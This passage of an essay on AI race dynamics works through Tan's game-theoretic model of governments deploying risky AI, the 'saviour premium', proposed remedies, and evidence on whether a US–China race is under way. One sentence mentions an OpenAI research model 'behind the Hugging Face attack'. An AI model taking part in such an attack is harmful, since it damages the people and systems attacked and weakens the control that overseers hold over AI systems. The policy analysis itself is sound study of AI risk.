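−(1 − *π*)*D*

The loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a government compares them. Deploying is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*.

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The government that deploys expects to lose 130, but the one that waits expects to lose 200, so both rush to be first. If each side would lose 2,000 in a disaster, the expected losses rise to 330 and 400, but going first is still better by 70. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which governments deploy despite expecting a loss. In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and doubling the loss from a disaster raises the upper limit to 512.5.

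The model assumes two identical governments that care only about expected values, that the loser gets almost nothing, and that a disaster hurts both equally. Most importantly, it assumes that if one government waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

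The result changes if the rival might also hold back. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys when the first government waits, and suppose nobody loses anything if neither deploys. Waiting then has an expected loss of 200 × *r*, so it is better than deploying if *r* is below 65 percent. This threshold depends on the size of the disaster. If the loss from a disaster were 2,000, the threshold would be 82.5 percent. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision only when a government is certain that its rival will deploy.

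This largely reconciles Tan's model with its opponents. Tan discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who examine governments that have not yet begun to race. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Katzke and Futerman similarly describe superintelligence as a problem of trust, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

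Governments find it harder to trust each other when each believes its own system is safer. Suppose each gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe but its rival's only 70 percent. Each now expects to lose 300 if its rival deploys, so it should deploy first if it thinks the chance of the rival deploying is above about 43 percent, down from 65 percent. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium," and it grows with the size of the disaster. He cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning, since each has justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

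A threat of sabotage doesn't cancel out, because only the government that deploys suffers it. If sabotage added a loss of more than 70 to deploying first, a government would do better to wait even if it were certain its rival would deploy. So self-deterrence doesn't make threats redundant in a race, though the threats still have to be believable.

Tan recommends two less violent remedies. One is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The other is an agreement to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 44 percent of it to ensure that neither side gained by going first. The deposit might restrain companies within one country, but no authority could collect it from both the United States and China.

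### Naming the danger and going on

Much therefore depends on whether governments think a race is already under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that it was not, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries and many advanced models were free to download. They also doubted that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else, since rivals might steal its model. If it couldn't, a government that raced alone would do no better than if both held back, and it would make its rival more likely to start racing. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

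American leaders have talked as though the race had begun. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 that it is important to take measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." A Chinese official who believed these statements would estimate *r* to be higher.

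The companies describe the danger more openly than the government does. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," Amodei expressed concern about cyberattacks, bioterrorism and swarms of AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already acknowledged that controlling advanced AI is an unsolved problem, and both have kept building more capable models.

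Knowing about the danger has therefore not been enough to make the leading developers stop. Fear may still have affected them. OpenAI stopped using the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and nobody can observe how much faster the companies would have gone if they had been less worried. Their warnings may also be sincere even though they have continued, since a company that thinks its rivals will build the same systems less carefully has a reason to go on even if it is badly frightened. A public call to slow down might do more if other developers believed it, because each would then have less reason to expect the others to go first.
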